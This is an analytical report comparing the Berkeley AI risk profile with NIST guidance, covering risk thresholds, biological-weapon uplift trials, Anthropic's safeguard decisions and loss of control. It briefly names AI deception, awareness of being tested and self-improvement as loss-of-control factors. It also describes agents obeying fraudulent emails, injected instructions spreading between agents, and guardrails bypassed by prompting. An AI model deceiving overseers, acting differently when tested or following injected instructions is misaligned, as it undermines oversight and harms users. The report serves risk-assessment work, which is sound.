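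9. Report risk factors to people inside and outside the organization (Govern 4.2).

The authors don't give a formula for choosing these nine, but the choice follows from what they consider distinctive about general-purpose models. Many products depend on the same model, so a single flaw can appear in all of them. The models also make malicious work easier, and they develop abilities that nobody planned. A company could complete the framework's entries on its mission or the system's business value without learning anything about these problems. (For the entry on business value, the authors have nothing to add to NIST.)

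The second step assigns work that developers and deployers would otherwise leave to each other. The developer is responsible for testing whether the model can help with weapons, while a bank that uses the model remains responsible for bad advice to its borrowers.

Developers learn what a model can do only after training it. Barrett and colleagues also partly address this problem by recommending that developers scale up in increments of computing power, data or model size, with red-teaming and other tests after each increase. An ability that seems to appear suddenly in a large model may be partly visible in a smaller one if the tests use the right measure, and it is easier to respond at that stage. This approach lets developers map risks several times during development and stop before making the largest investment.

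The seventh step partly addresses MIRI's complaint about AI 600-1, that organizations might assume a risk is small because it is hard to measure. Under the Berkeley guidance, organizations should not ignore such a risk, especially if its impact could be severe, and should return to it later. But if the risk still can't be measured when a company wants to release its model, a tracking record doesn't settle whether the company should go ahead.

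### A coding model, step by step

A hypothetical company is about to release a model that writes software and can also run commands on a computer by itself.

**Map 1.1** asks for intended purposes, which the company can state only vaguely. Barrett and colleagues tell it to identify "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses", whether or not the model has a specific purpose. They also want developers to consider the tools that customers are likely to connect to the model. The company might write:

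- Uses: writing and repairing software, and finding security flaws in the customer's own code.
- Misuses: writing malware, breaking into networks, and searching stolen files for material worth a ransom.
- Likely tools: a command line, code repositories and access to the web.
- Impacts on individuals: exposure of private files, or delayed treatment if an attack shuts down a hospital's computers.
- Impacts on groups and society: fewer jobs for junior programmers, and outages of essential services.

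For impacts on individuals, the profile has questions based on articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stolen files come under Article 12, on privacy, and the hospital attack under Article 3, on life and personal security. Articles 23 and 25, on decent work and an adequate standard of living, would lead the company to consider the programmers. These people need not be users of the model, so a developer that started from its customer list would probably miss most of them.

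What counts as "reasonably foreseeable" is debatable, but less so each year. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organizations in one month. No developer of a coding model could now call that misuse unforeseeable. Listing potential misuses early can also influence later decisions. OpenAI listed several kinds when it announced GPT-2 in 2019, and Barrett and colleagues think the list influenced which uses the company later disallowed for GPT-3.

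Under **Map 1.5**, Berkeley's guidance is to set limits that prevent risks with a "substantial probability of inadequately mitigated significant, severe, or catastrophic outcomes". A limit can be a number, a description or both. It should reflect the company's risk tolerance and "broadly recognized notions of unacceptable risks" to users, communities, society and the planet. NIST's definition of risk tolerance mentions only the organization's readiness to bear risk.

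In one fairly specific example from the profile, a company could decide not to develop or deploy AI agents that are capable enough to cause physical or psychological harm, for instance through advanced manipulation, and that also have a substantial chance of not following human intentions in ways nobody can adequately prevent or detect. Because both conditions have to hold, this would not rule out a capable agent that reliably does what people intend, or an unreliable one too weak to hurt anyone.

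For frontier models, the Berkeley profile suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the worst plausible failure and the unacceptable level, as engineers do in other fields. The coding company could start with a staged break-in exercise for people with no security training. It might decide that the model would be unacceptable if people using it had a completion rate 25 percentage points higher than similar people using a search engine. To leave a margin, the company would then set the release limit at 15 points.

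This is more useful than NIST's test of whether catastrophic risks "are present", since the company can run the exercise and compare the result with a number. But the company chose the number, and Barrett and colleagues don't say how probable an outcome must be to count as substantial, so another developer could choose 40 points and still claim to follow the profile.

Under **Map 5.1**, the developer looks for factors that could make an impact severe or catastrophic. At the deployment stage these include:

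- bias that affects large numbers of people in the same way
- damage to social trust or democratic processes
- simultaneous failures in several critical settings, such as infrastructure
- high-impact misuse, including for weapons and cyberattacks
- objectives that the developer specified badly or that the model learned wrongly
- the ability to cause physical harm directly, for example through robots
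- disruption of the labor market

The profile adds factors for the most advanced models, and these may also matter during development. Most of them, such as deception, recursive self-improvement and awareness of being tested, concern loss of control. AI 600-1 has no category for any of these factors.

The more factors are present, the greater the likely impact, particularly if they interact. The coding company would tick at least misuse and the ability to act as an agent. It would probably tick simultaneous failures too, because thousands of products might contain the same mistake in code the model wrote. The profile has no system for combining the ticks into a score, although its authors say they may add one in a future version.

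After rating the impact on a scale, the developer can try to quantify it, for instance in deaths or years of healthy life lost. The profile acknowledges that this is difficult but says it can show which scenarios are orders of magnitude worse than others. It also calls for priorities to reflect magnitude as well as likelihood, especially where harm would be irreversible or catastrophic.

In one invented scenario, 20 criminals a month each use the coding model to extort 17 organizations, at an average cost of $200,000 per organization, or $68 million a month in total. In another, an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of shutting down a regional power grid, at a cost of $5 billion. The expected loss from the grid attack is $5 million a month, about one-fourteenth of the loss from extortion. But a single grid attack would do as much damage as about six years of extortion, so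 the Berkeley guidance would keep it high on the company's list of risks.

The Berkeley profile gives weaker guidance on likelihood. It advises developers to consult databases of AI incidents, which would help with the extortion figure but hardly at all with the one-in-a-thousand chance. For rare or novel events, it refers readers to research on expert judgment and modeling. The profile is much more useful than AI 600-1 for recognizing a catastrophe, but not much more useful for estimating how likely one is.

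### The two profiles compared

| | Berkeley profile, version 1.1 | NIST's AI 600-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models, including those for research or internal use | Generative AI, organized around twelve risks |
| Main audience | Developers of large, state-of-the-art models | Organizations that develop, deploy or use generative AI |
| Catastrophic risk | Looking for it is a minimum step (Map 5.1); the factors include weapons, simultaneous failures and loss of control | Covers weapons and cyberattacks; omits risks that NIST considered speculative |
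| Thresholds | Setting them is a minimum step (Map 1.5), but each developer chooses the level | No actions under Map 1.5; Govern 1.3 suggests minimum thresholds for approving deployment |

The profiles also overlap, because Barrett and colleagues reprint or summarize the NIST actions they find most valuable. Under Map 5.1 they include only three of NIST's six actions, and none of the three would help the coding company rate a grid attack. Barrett and colleagues wrote almost all the useful material on severe harm in the Berkeley entry themselves.

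They are also stricter than NIST about publishing model weights. They advise developers to first offer access they can withdraw, wait long enough to see whether substantial harms emerge, and publish the weights only once they are sufficiently confident. They expect this confidence to be hardest to establish for the most capable models. They argue that smaller open models and better documentation of closed ones can provide many of the benefits of openness, though researchers who need to study or modify the largest models might disagree.

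### Trying the guidance on released models

To see how the guidance might work in practice, the Berkeley team applied version 1.0 to four models already on the market: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team rated how far each developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they found too little information. They used only public information.

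An exercise like this can show whether the steps are clear enough to apply to a real model, and how much an outsider can find out about each step. If a system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model, describes a red-team test and its results, that is decent evidence that the developer did some red-teaming. A rating of "unclear" identifies work that the public can't check.

The ratings are a weaker measure of how well a company manages risk, because they depend on what it discloses. A developer that ran poor weapons tests and described them at length could easily get a higher rating than one that ran excellent tests and kept them secret. Internal risk limits are a particular problem, since a company may have set one under Map 1.5 without announcing it.

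The authors acknowledged the test's two main limits. They had only public information, and they applied the guidance as outsiders after release, whereas a developer would use it while building the model. The test therefore couldn't show how much the work costs, or whether using the guidance would have led anyone to stop or change a model. The raters had also written the guidance, so they already knew what each step meant. A stronger test would give two independent teams the same confidential records and compare their ratings.

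For version 1.1, the team tried the guidance on newer models in a separate report. The nine steps hardly changed between the two versions.

### Setting the limit

The hardest question Map 1.5 leaves to developers is where to set the limit. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies committed to defining thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers and governments might set these thresholds. All five authors also worked on version 1.1 of the profile.

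They cover eight kinds of risk: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption. An earlier draft, from November 2024, covered only capabilities that malicious people could exploit. After two workshops and written comments, the authors decided this was too narrow, partly because a focus on futuristic capabilities could distract from harms already happening.

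Several of their recommendations would change how the coding company uses its 15-point limit.

Suppose the trial finds that the model raises novices' completion rate by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 18. The average is below the threshold, but the top of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues say that an interval overlapping the threshold should lead to more work with a larger sample. With four times as many participants, the interval would be about half as wide, or roughly 3 to 13 if the average stayed the same, and the company could release the model with more confidence.

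The authors also recommend setting some thresholds without counting on the model's guardrails, because users can get around nearly all of them with clever prompts or remove them by further training. The company would then test a version that doesn't refuse to help. The company might object that no customer can buy that version, and that a well-monitored service is safer than the test suggests. This objection has some merit for a hosted model but none for one with published weights. For open models, the authors suggest setting capability limits well short of human expertise, perhaps halfway.

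It also matters whether a company compares its new model with a search engine or with models already available. Raman and colleagues accept that comparing it with existing models can be informative, but call relying on that comparison a "slippery slope". If each release is allowed to add 5% to the risk of the one before, ten releases could raise the risk by 63%, although no single increase looks alarming. Nobody can withdraw an earlier open-weight model if its release turns out to have been a mistake.

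To leave a margin, the authors would set the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes severe. They define substantial as "something greater than detectable". This definition is shaky because what a study can detect depends on its size, a problem the coding company's fixed limit doesn't have. A trial with 50 people might miss a 10-point increase that a trial with 5,000 would easily find.

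The paper calls for thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. The coding company's limit comes close to meeting that standard. But the paper's own definition of intolerable risk includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and two evaluators could agree on every fact about such a change and still disagree about whether it was unwelcome. This problem seems to result from the paper's broader scope. The paper offers recommendations for some outcomes in each category but says it doesn't draw explicit red lines. It defends "good, not perfect" thresholds on the grounds that waiting for better data would leave severe harms unprevented.

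*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a later paper that cites theirs, offers a way to turn broad concerns about cyberattacks into indicators people can measure and monitor, though it doesn't propose a definitive threshold either. Such indicators would help the coding company more than another definition of intolerable risk.

### Mapping agents

In version 1.1 of the profile, Barrett and colleagues listed AI agents as a subject for future versions. In February 2026, the Berkeley center published a separate 67-page profile for agents, written by Madkour, Newman, Raman, Jackson, Murphy and Charlotte Yuan. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), they argue that guidance centered on models may not be enough for agents, because much of the risk depends on the tools an agent can use, its surroundings and the other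 agents it deals with. The center had changed its wording from "systems" to "models" a year earlier, but has largely changed it back for agents.

The new profile lets the coding company describe its product more precisely. An organization places each agent on a scale of autonomy from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where people only observe. Agents at L4 and L5 need extra oversight, including emergency shutdown and full activity logs. The same model might be at L1 when it suggests lines of code and at L4 when it runs overnight on a company's servers, so it may need several maps.

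The profile also warns that an agent's risk is more than the sum of the risks of its separate abilities. An assistant that reads email is fairly safe, and so is one that pays approved invoices. An assistant that does both might obey a fraudulent email and send money to a thief. Mapping therefore has to consider abilities in combination, and the work grows quickly. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three.

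Interactions between agents also make risks harder to map. One agent may treat another's mistake as fact and pass it on, or a malicious instruction may spread among agents like a computer worm. Testing each agent alone would miss both problems, so the profile directs red teams to test groups of agents and look for effects that take several steps to appear.

These additions make the map more accurate but harder to complete. The authors admit that many techniques for measuring these risks are underdeveloped, that people classify agents inconsistently, and that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose models. They add that commercial pressure may lead some companies to neglect the work.

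### Length, compliance and judgment

The tables of guidance in version 1.1 run to nearly 60 pages, and developers are meant to use them alongside NIST's framework and Playbook. The tables are fairly repetitive, and several entries mainly refer the reader to other entries. The nine minimum steps and a short guide are meant to address this problem. According to the profile, companies that build on someone else's model should face minimal costs, since most of the expensive guidance applies only to the few organizations that train large models.

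That is a reasonable answer for a frontier developer, which can afford staff to read 60 pages. The nine steps still involve a lot of work. The eighth alone could include outside audits, repeated testing during training and a staged release. The profile also covers small laboratories that publish open models, and they might struggle to do all this properly.

Barrett and colleagues agree with critics that voluntary guidance is not enough. Their 2023 article cited the leadership crisis at OpenAI that November as evidence of "the fragility of any voluntary commitments that depend upon executive buy-in". They called for mandatory standards for developers of general-purpose models, and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. In the meantime, they hope that shared norms will let careful companies compete without cutting corners. They also suggested in 2022 that courts and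 insurers might expect companies to follow NIST's guidance as part of due care. That argument is weaker for a university's profile than for a federal agency's guidance, though a court could still treat the profile as evidence of good practice.

The reliance on developers' own judgment is harder to fix. The company that wants to sell the model decides which misuses are foreseeable, what counts as severe and where to set the limit. To restrain this discretion, the profile says the developer should record the options it considered and the reasons for its choices, share details with auditors when publishing them would be dangerous, and have a team independent of the designers assess the model's impacts. The profile acknowledges the same weakness in its own guidance, which it says rests on the literature, industry practice, outside comments and "ultimately our own judgment".

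Raman and colleagues want governments, rather than the company, to set the severity of harm that society will accept. Researchers and civil society would assess how severe the wider harms are, and developers would make sure that their models stay within the limits. Developers would still have to estimate the risk of sudden catastrophes, since they know their models best. This division is sensible, but it depends on governments setting the limits. Until they do, an outsider who read the coding company's map could argue that 15 points was too high, and the company could release the model anyway.

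## Chemical and biological weapons uplift

A risk threshold is useful only if the developer can estimate the risk it is meant to limit. Chemical and biological weapons are a good test case because researchers have run controlled experiments to measure uplift, the ability a model adds compared with what the same person could do without it. NIST AI 600-1 lacks a step for estimating how likely harm from these weapons is. NIST put that step in AI 800-1, which is still a draft.

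### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, released the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024. The second draft followed on 15 January 2025 and, according to the Federal Register notice (2025), added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyberattacks. NIST took comments until 15 March 2025 and has not published a final version.

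The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses the companies that train models. It covers only deliberate misuse, so loss of control is out of scope. The first of its seven objectives, identifying potential misuse risk, corresponds to Map. NIST wants developers to meet this objective before they develop the model, and divides it into three practices.

**Anticipating capabilities.** Developers can't test a model before it exists, so NIST suggests looking at "proxy models", which are deployed models with similar capabilities. The developer collects evidence on how often people misuse the proxies, how useful they are for dangerous tasks and how well their safeguards work. It then records how it expects the new model to differ and how uncertain that forecast is. If the new model might need stronger safeguards, the developer should test it more often during training and plan for additional safeguards.

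This works well for a company that is a year behind its competitors, since it can study their models. The company with the most capable model has only weaker models to use as proxies, and must guess how much the next model will improve on them.

**Threat profiles.** A threat profile has four parts: who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how far the model would help with each task, and the harm that would result. A developer about to train a general-purpose model might write:

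- Actor: one person with an undergraduate science degree, little laboratory experience and no access to a professional facility.
- Tasks: planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work and release.
- Help from the model: probably a lot with planning, some with laboratory problems, and little with obtaining equipment.
- Harm: an outbreak of a known infectious disease.

Another profile for the same model might describe a government program with experienced scientists. NIST notes that some actors are already likely to succeed by certain routes, so a model would add less to their chances. It also suggests profiles for organized violent groups and for individuals with advanced scientific training.

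Threat profiles avoid much of the problem with Map 1.1 because the developer can start from one dangerous user instead of the model's purpose. The developer may still overlook the user who matters most, so NIST also wants it to record how it chose its profiles and plan how to add new ones.

To assess risk, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of harm for each profile, as under Map 5.1. AI 800-1 covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. The developer also considers how many people might want to cause the harm, what obstacles they face and how well society could respond.

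In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST sorts the barriers to an attack into technical, operational and motivational ones. Technical barriers are gaps in knowledge and skill. Operational barriers include the need for money and equipment, and suppliers who screen their customers. Motivational barriers include fear of getting caught and the belief that an attack would be too hard. A model could weaken that belief just by making the work look manageable.

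### The marginal-risk calculation

NIST doesn't give a formula, but it says that a model could increase the number of people who try, their success rate or the damage they do. If the model changes only the success rate, the calculation is:

extra expected deaths per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose two people a year attempt an attack, the model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. (These numbers are invented.) The model then adds 2 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 40 expected deaths a year.

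If the model also attracts new attackers, the developer has to calculate the total risk with and without it. Without the model, the expected toll is 2 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 20 deaths a year. If attempts double to four, the expected toll with the model is 4 × 0.003 × 10,000 = 120, so the model adds 100 deaths a year. Of these, 40 come from the higher chance of success for the two people who would have tried anyway, and 60 come from the two new attempts.

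A model could also increase the risk without improving anyone's chance of success. If its confident but useless advice persuaded two more people a year to try, at the old 0.1% chance of success, it would add 20 expected deaths a year. An experiment that measures only success rates would not detect this increase.

The chance of at least one successful attack in a given year would rise from about 0.2% to 1.2%, or from once in 500 years to about once in 80. In most years nobody would die, so an average of 100 extra deaths a year is an odd way to describe this risk.

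The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the chance of success is 0.1% with a search engine, and models already on the market have raised it to 0.28%. A new model that raises it to 0.3% adds 40 expected deaths compared with the search engine, but only 4 compared with the older models. NIST includes existing models among the alternatives that a developer should consider. That comparison is the right one for judging whether a particular release makes things worse, but Raman and colleagues called it a slippery slope. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, which avoids that problem.

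### Early studies and Anthropic's 2025 decision

RAND and OpenAI published uplift studies in early 2024. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most public studies with human participants, including these two, tested planning on paper and finding information. (An LLM is a large language model.) Such studies can help estimate part of the success rate, but a person with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. They also tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

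Anthropic ran uplift trials before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the trials measured how much a model without its usual safeguards could help a novice trying to create a biological weapon, compared with Google or less advanced models. Biosecurity experts graded the results. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told Time that Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than either Google or the earlier models.

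Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two sets of measures, one that makes the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and another that makes its weights harder to steal. Anthropic did not claim that the model was dangerous, and later called the decision precautionary because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop chemical or biological weapons.

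This decision rule settles a case the AI RMF leaves open, in which a developer can't show whether a catastrophic risk is present. Anthropic chose caution, which cost it much less than stopping would have, because it added safeguards and still sold the model. Those safeguards were better suited to the lone novice than to the government program. According to Time, the company still judged itself vulnerable to attackers with the resources of a nation-state.

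### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

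Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for the tasks. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 model users (5.2%) and five of the 76 participants in the other group (6.6%) did. Model users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% vs. 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of model users reached the step.

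So few people finished that the main comparison is not very informative. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model users would complete the core tasks. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of falling in that range if the statistical model is right. AI might therefore have reduced novices' chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

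Applying these multipliers to the earlier example assumes that a multiplier for one laboratory task also applies to a whole attack. On that assumption, the chance of success would rise from 0.1% to about 0.14%, adding about 8 expected deaths a year. The ends of the interval give a range from 5 fewer deaths to 32 more. The tripling in the original example is just outside this range. If attempts also doubled, the central estimate would be 37 extra deaths, but the trial provides no evidence on the number of attempts.

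A real attack would probably be harder than the trial in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants treat the tasks separately. But the trial may underestimate the danger in other ways, because most participants weren't skilled at using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyze. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

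### The dispute over the bottleneck

Many people took the trial as evidence that the main obstacle for novices is a lack of tacit knowledge rather than a lack of information. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. The trial offers some support for this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show manual techniques. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

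Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offered another explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, reviewed participants' lab notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a task in which participants had to choose the right DNA pieces and assembly method before starting the practical work. The models should have been good at this choice because it takes only analysis on a computer.

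The original researchers counted 56 model users as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 29 used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29. The lower rate of 21%, which had suggested that practical skill was the main problem, was based on all 56.

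Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper bound on the success rate at the practical step, since some people with the wrong materials might have failed anyway. The 29 may also have been more able than the rest. Even at 41%, most of the people with a workable plan failed in the laboratory. The reanalysis therefore shows that bad advice was one of the bottlenecks, but not that practical skill was unimportant.

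The results for growing cells count against the view that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. Experts had expected this task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals may rely too much on inexperience to stop people. Their team works at SecureBio, which helped develop several biology tests that Anthropic uses.

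Obtaining physical materials is a different kind of barrier, and NIST notes that controls on them may matter much more to the real-world risk than anything a model can do. Active Site's trial provides no evidence on this because its laboratory was fully stocked.

The answer makes a large difference to the calculation. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each of three stages: planning, laboratory work, and obtaining materials and releasing the weapon. The overall chance of success is 0.1%. A model that triples the chance of a sound plan also triples the overall chance, which adds 40 expected deaths, as in the first example. Now suppose planning already has an 80% chance of success, but the other stages are hard enough to keep the overall chance at 0.1%. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance only to 0.125%, which adds 5 expected deaths.

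A developer should therefore record which stages it thinks are hardest, along with the evidence, and revisit the answer with each new model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that future trials with newer models may show more uplift.

### Newer models and expert teams

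Anthropic's recent evaluations use two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The second, CB-2, covers new weapons. The company has treated its top models in 2026 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

In April, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate Claude Mythos Preview's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Anthropic would treat a median of 2 as a meaningful signal of CB-1. For CB-2, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give a 4. The median was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. The test is fairly clear because an outsider can see which ratings would have changed the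 conclusion.

The definition of CB-2 changed soon afterward. In April, the threshold was significant help for groups seeking weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this already applied to many models, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June, a model had to be able to replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. The revision had a sensible purpose, but the April and June findings of "not crossed" refer to somewhat different thresholds.

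The June system card, for Claude Mythos 5, describes three exercises with human participants:

| Exercise | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a catastrophic biological attack | Five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | Teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps; every plan had critical gaps |
| Planning with a new chemical agent | Seven PhD chemists with the model and three with only the internet | Moderate uplift overall, and significantly better results than the internet group |
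| Protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an AI expert, for 16 hours | Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams |

The crop exercise was a harmless way to test whether a model can replace specialist knowledge, and Anthropic considered it the strongest evidence for CB-2 from any single evaluation. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team did it without AI. Non-specialist teams took the top two places, which is weak evidence because there were only three teams on each side. If all six teams had been equally good, this would still have happened one time in five. The result is consistent with the model having closed the gap between specialists and non-specialists, but specialists could easily still have an advantage.

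Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It found the model weak at generating open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. It also thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve the team's chances of developing a new weapon.

The risk can therefore rise even if a model stays below the threshold. Suppose an expert team attempts one attack every ten years, the model raises the team's chance of success from 5% to 7%, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The model adds 0.1 × 0.02 × 100,000 = 200 expected deaths a year, five times as many as in the novice example. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a developer should assess expert teams as well as lone novices.

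Anthropic reached the same overall conclusion in its later *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September) and Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September). MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that the conclusion depended mostly on exercises with human experts. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons, so a single different opinion could matter a lot.

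In November, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 with one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first exercise and 14 of 16 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and participants' opinions of what they could have done alone are weaker evidence than results from a control group.

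Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that the model hadn't reached CB-2. But he wanted to know what result would have changed the company's mind, and doubted that this method would detect a dangerous model in advance.

Governments have published less evidence. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported in October that the UK AI Security Institute had found models improving on biology questions but still struggling to complete a DNA design task from start to finish. This fits Anthropic's results, in which models do better on separate questions than on long tasks.

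Automated tests are quicker than exercises with people, but many are now too easy for the best models. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while experts averaged 0.22. NIST recommends cheap tests mainly to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, followed by more expensive and precise tests if it might have one. A cheap test can no longer show this once a model easily beats the experts, so developers have to rely more on expert opinion, which is slower to collect and harder to check.

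Laboratory trials have trouble keeping up with model releases. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks in the fall of 2026. Even with no time for analysis, an eight-week trial that began on the day of the first release would have ended after the second and two weeks before the third. A developer can still use the old trial as evidence about a proxy model, as NIST suggests, but the gap between the proxy and the new model keeps growing.

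### Attempts, harm and safeguards

The trials and expert exercises all help estimate the chance that an attack would succeed, but none of them measures how many people will attempt one or how many would die if it succeeded.

Developers get some evidence of attempts by monitoring their own users. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) put the number of cases at five. The research could have been legitimate, so this number is not an estimate of attempted attacks. It could also be too low, because Anthropic can't see people who use other companies' models or hide what they are doing. Still, the cases suggest that developers should have a threat profile for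 trained scientists as well as one for novices.

Governments know more than developers about who might want such weapons, and much of what they know is secret. NIST therefore divides the work, with developers assessing what the model can do and government agencies providing information about threats. A developer without that information could estimate the number of attempts as a range. If the range were one attempt every five years to five a year, the 40 expected deaths in the first example would become 4 to 100, even if the model didn't increase the number of attempts.

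The number of deaths per successful attack is probably the least certain term. It depends on the weapon, on whether a disease spreads from person to person and on how quickly doctors respond. An average can also obscure how much of the danger comes from rare, very deadly attacks. If 99 of 100 successful attacks killed 100 people each and one killed 10 million, the average would be about 100,000 deaths per attack, but that one attack would account for nearly all the deaths.

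Developers have the most control over safeguards. The trial by Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so it estimates uplift before a developer's protections take effect. If a developer's classifiers removed nine-tenths of the uplift, the 40 extra deaths in the first example would fall to 4. The developer would need to test the nine-tenths figure, which would hold only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who stole the weights would get the full uplift, and Anthropic thought in June that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's weights.

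Since June, Anthropic has sold its most capable model in two versions. Fable is available to everyone but has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and organizations must apply for access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the terms of AI 800-1, the company can write different threat profiles for the two versions because it knows much more about who uses Mythos.

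Anthropic made all these decisions without publishing an estimate of attempts or expected deaths. It set thresholds for what a model can do and added safeguards when it could no longer show that the model was below them. A developer can follow that approach with the evidence it has, but it would mostly have to guess the two numbers needed for a full calculation. Without them, it can't quantify the risk that remains after the safeguards. Anthropic describes the remaining risk from new weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model". This is an answer to Map 5.1, but an outsider couldn't compare it with a limit.

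## Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Unlike the weapons calculations, which all began with a person who wants to do harm, it involves harm that comes from the system's own behavior. NIST left it out of AI 600-1, so a developer that wants to map it has to write most of the entries from scratch.

### What counts as losing control

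Definitions of loss of control differ mainly in how severe the outcome must be. The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review, and more than 30 countries backed its 2026 edition (Fattahi, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Its 2025 edition described AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same words and, citing the Safety Report, concludes that current systems aren't capable enough to cause a loss of control in this sense.

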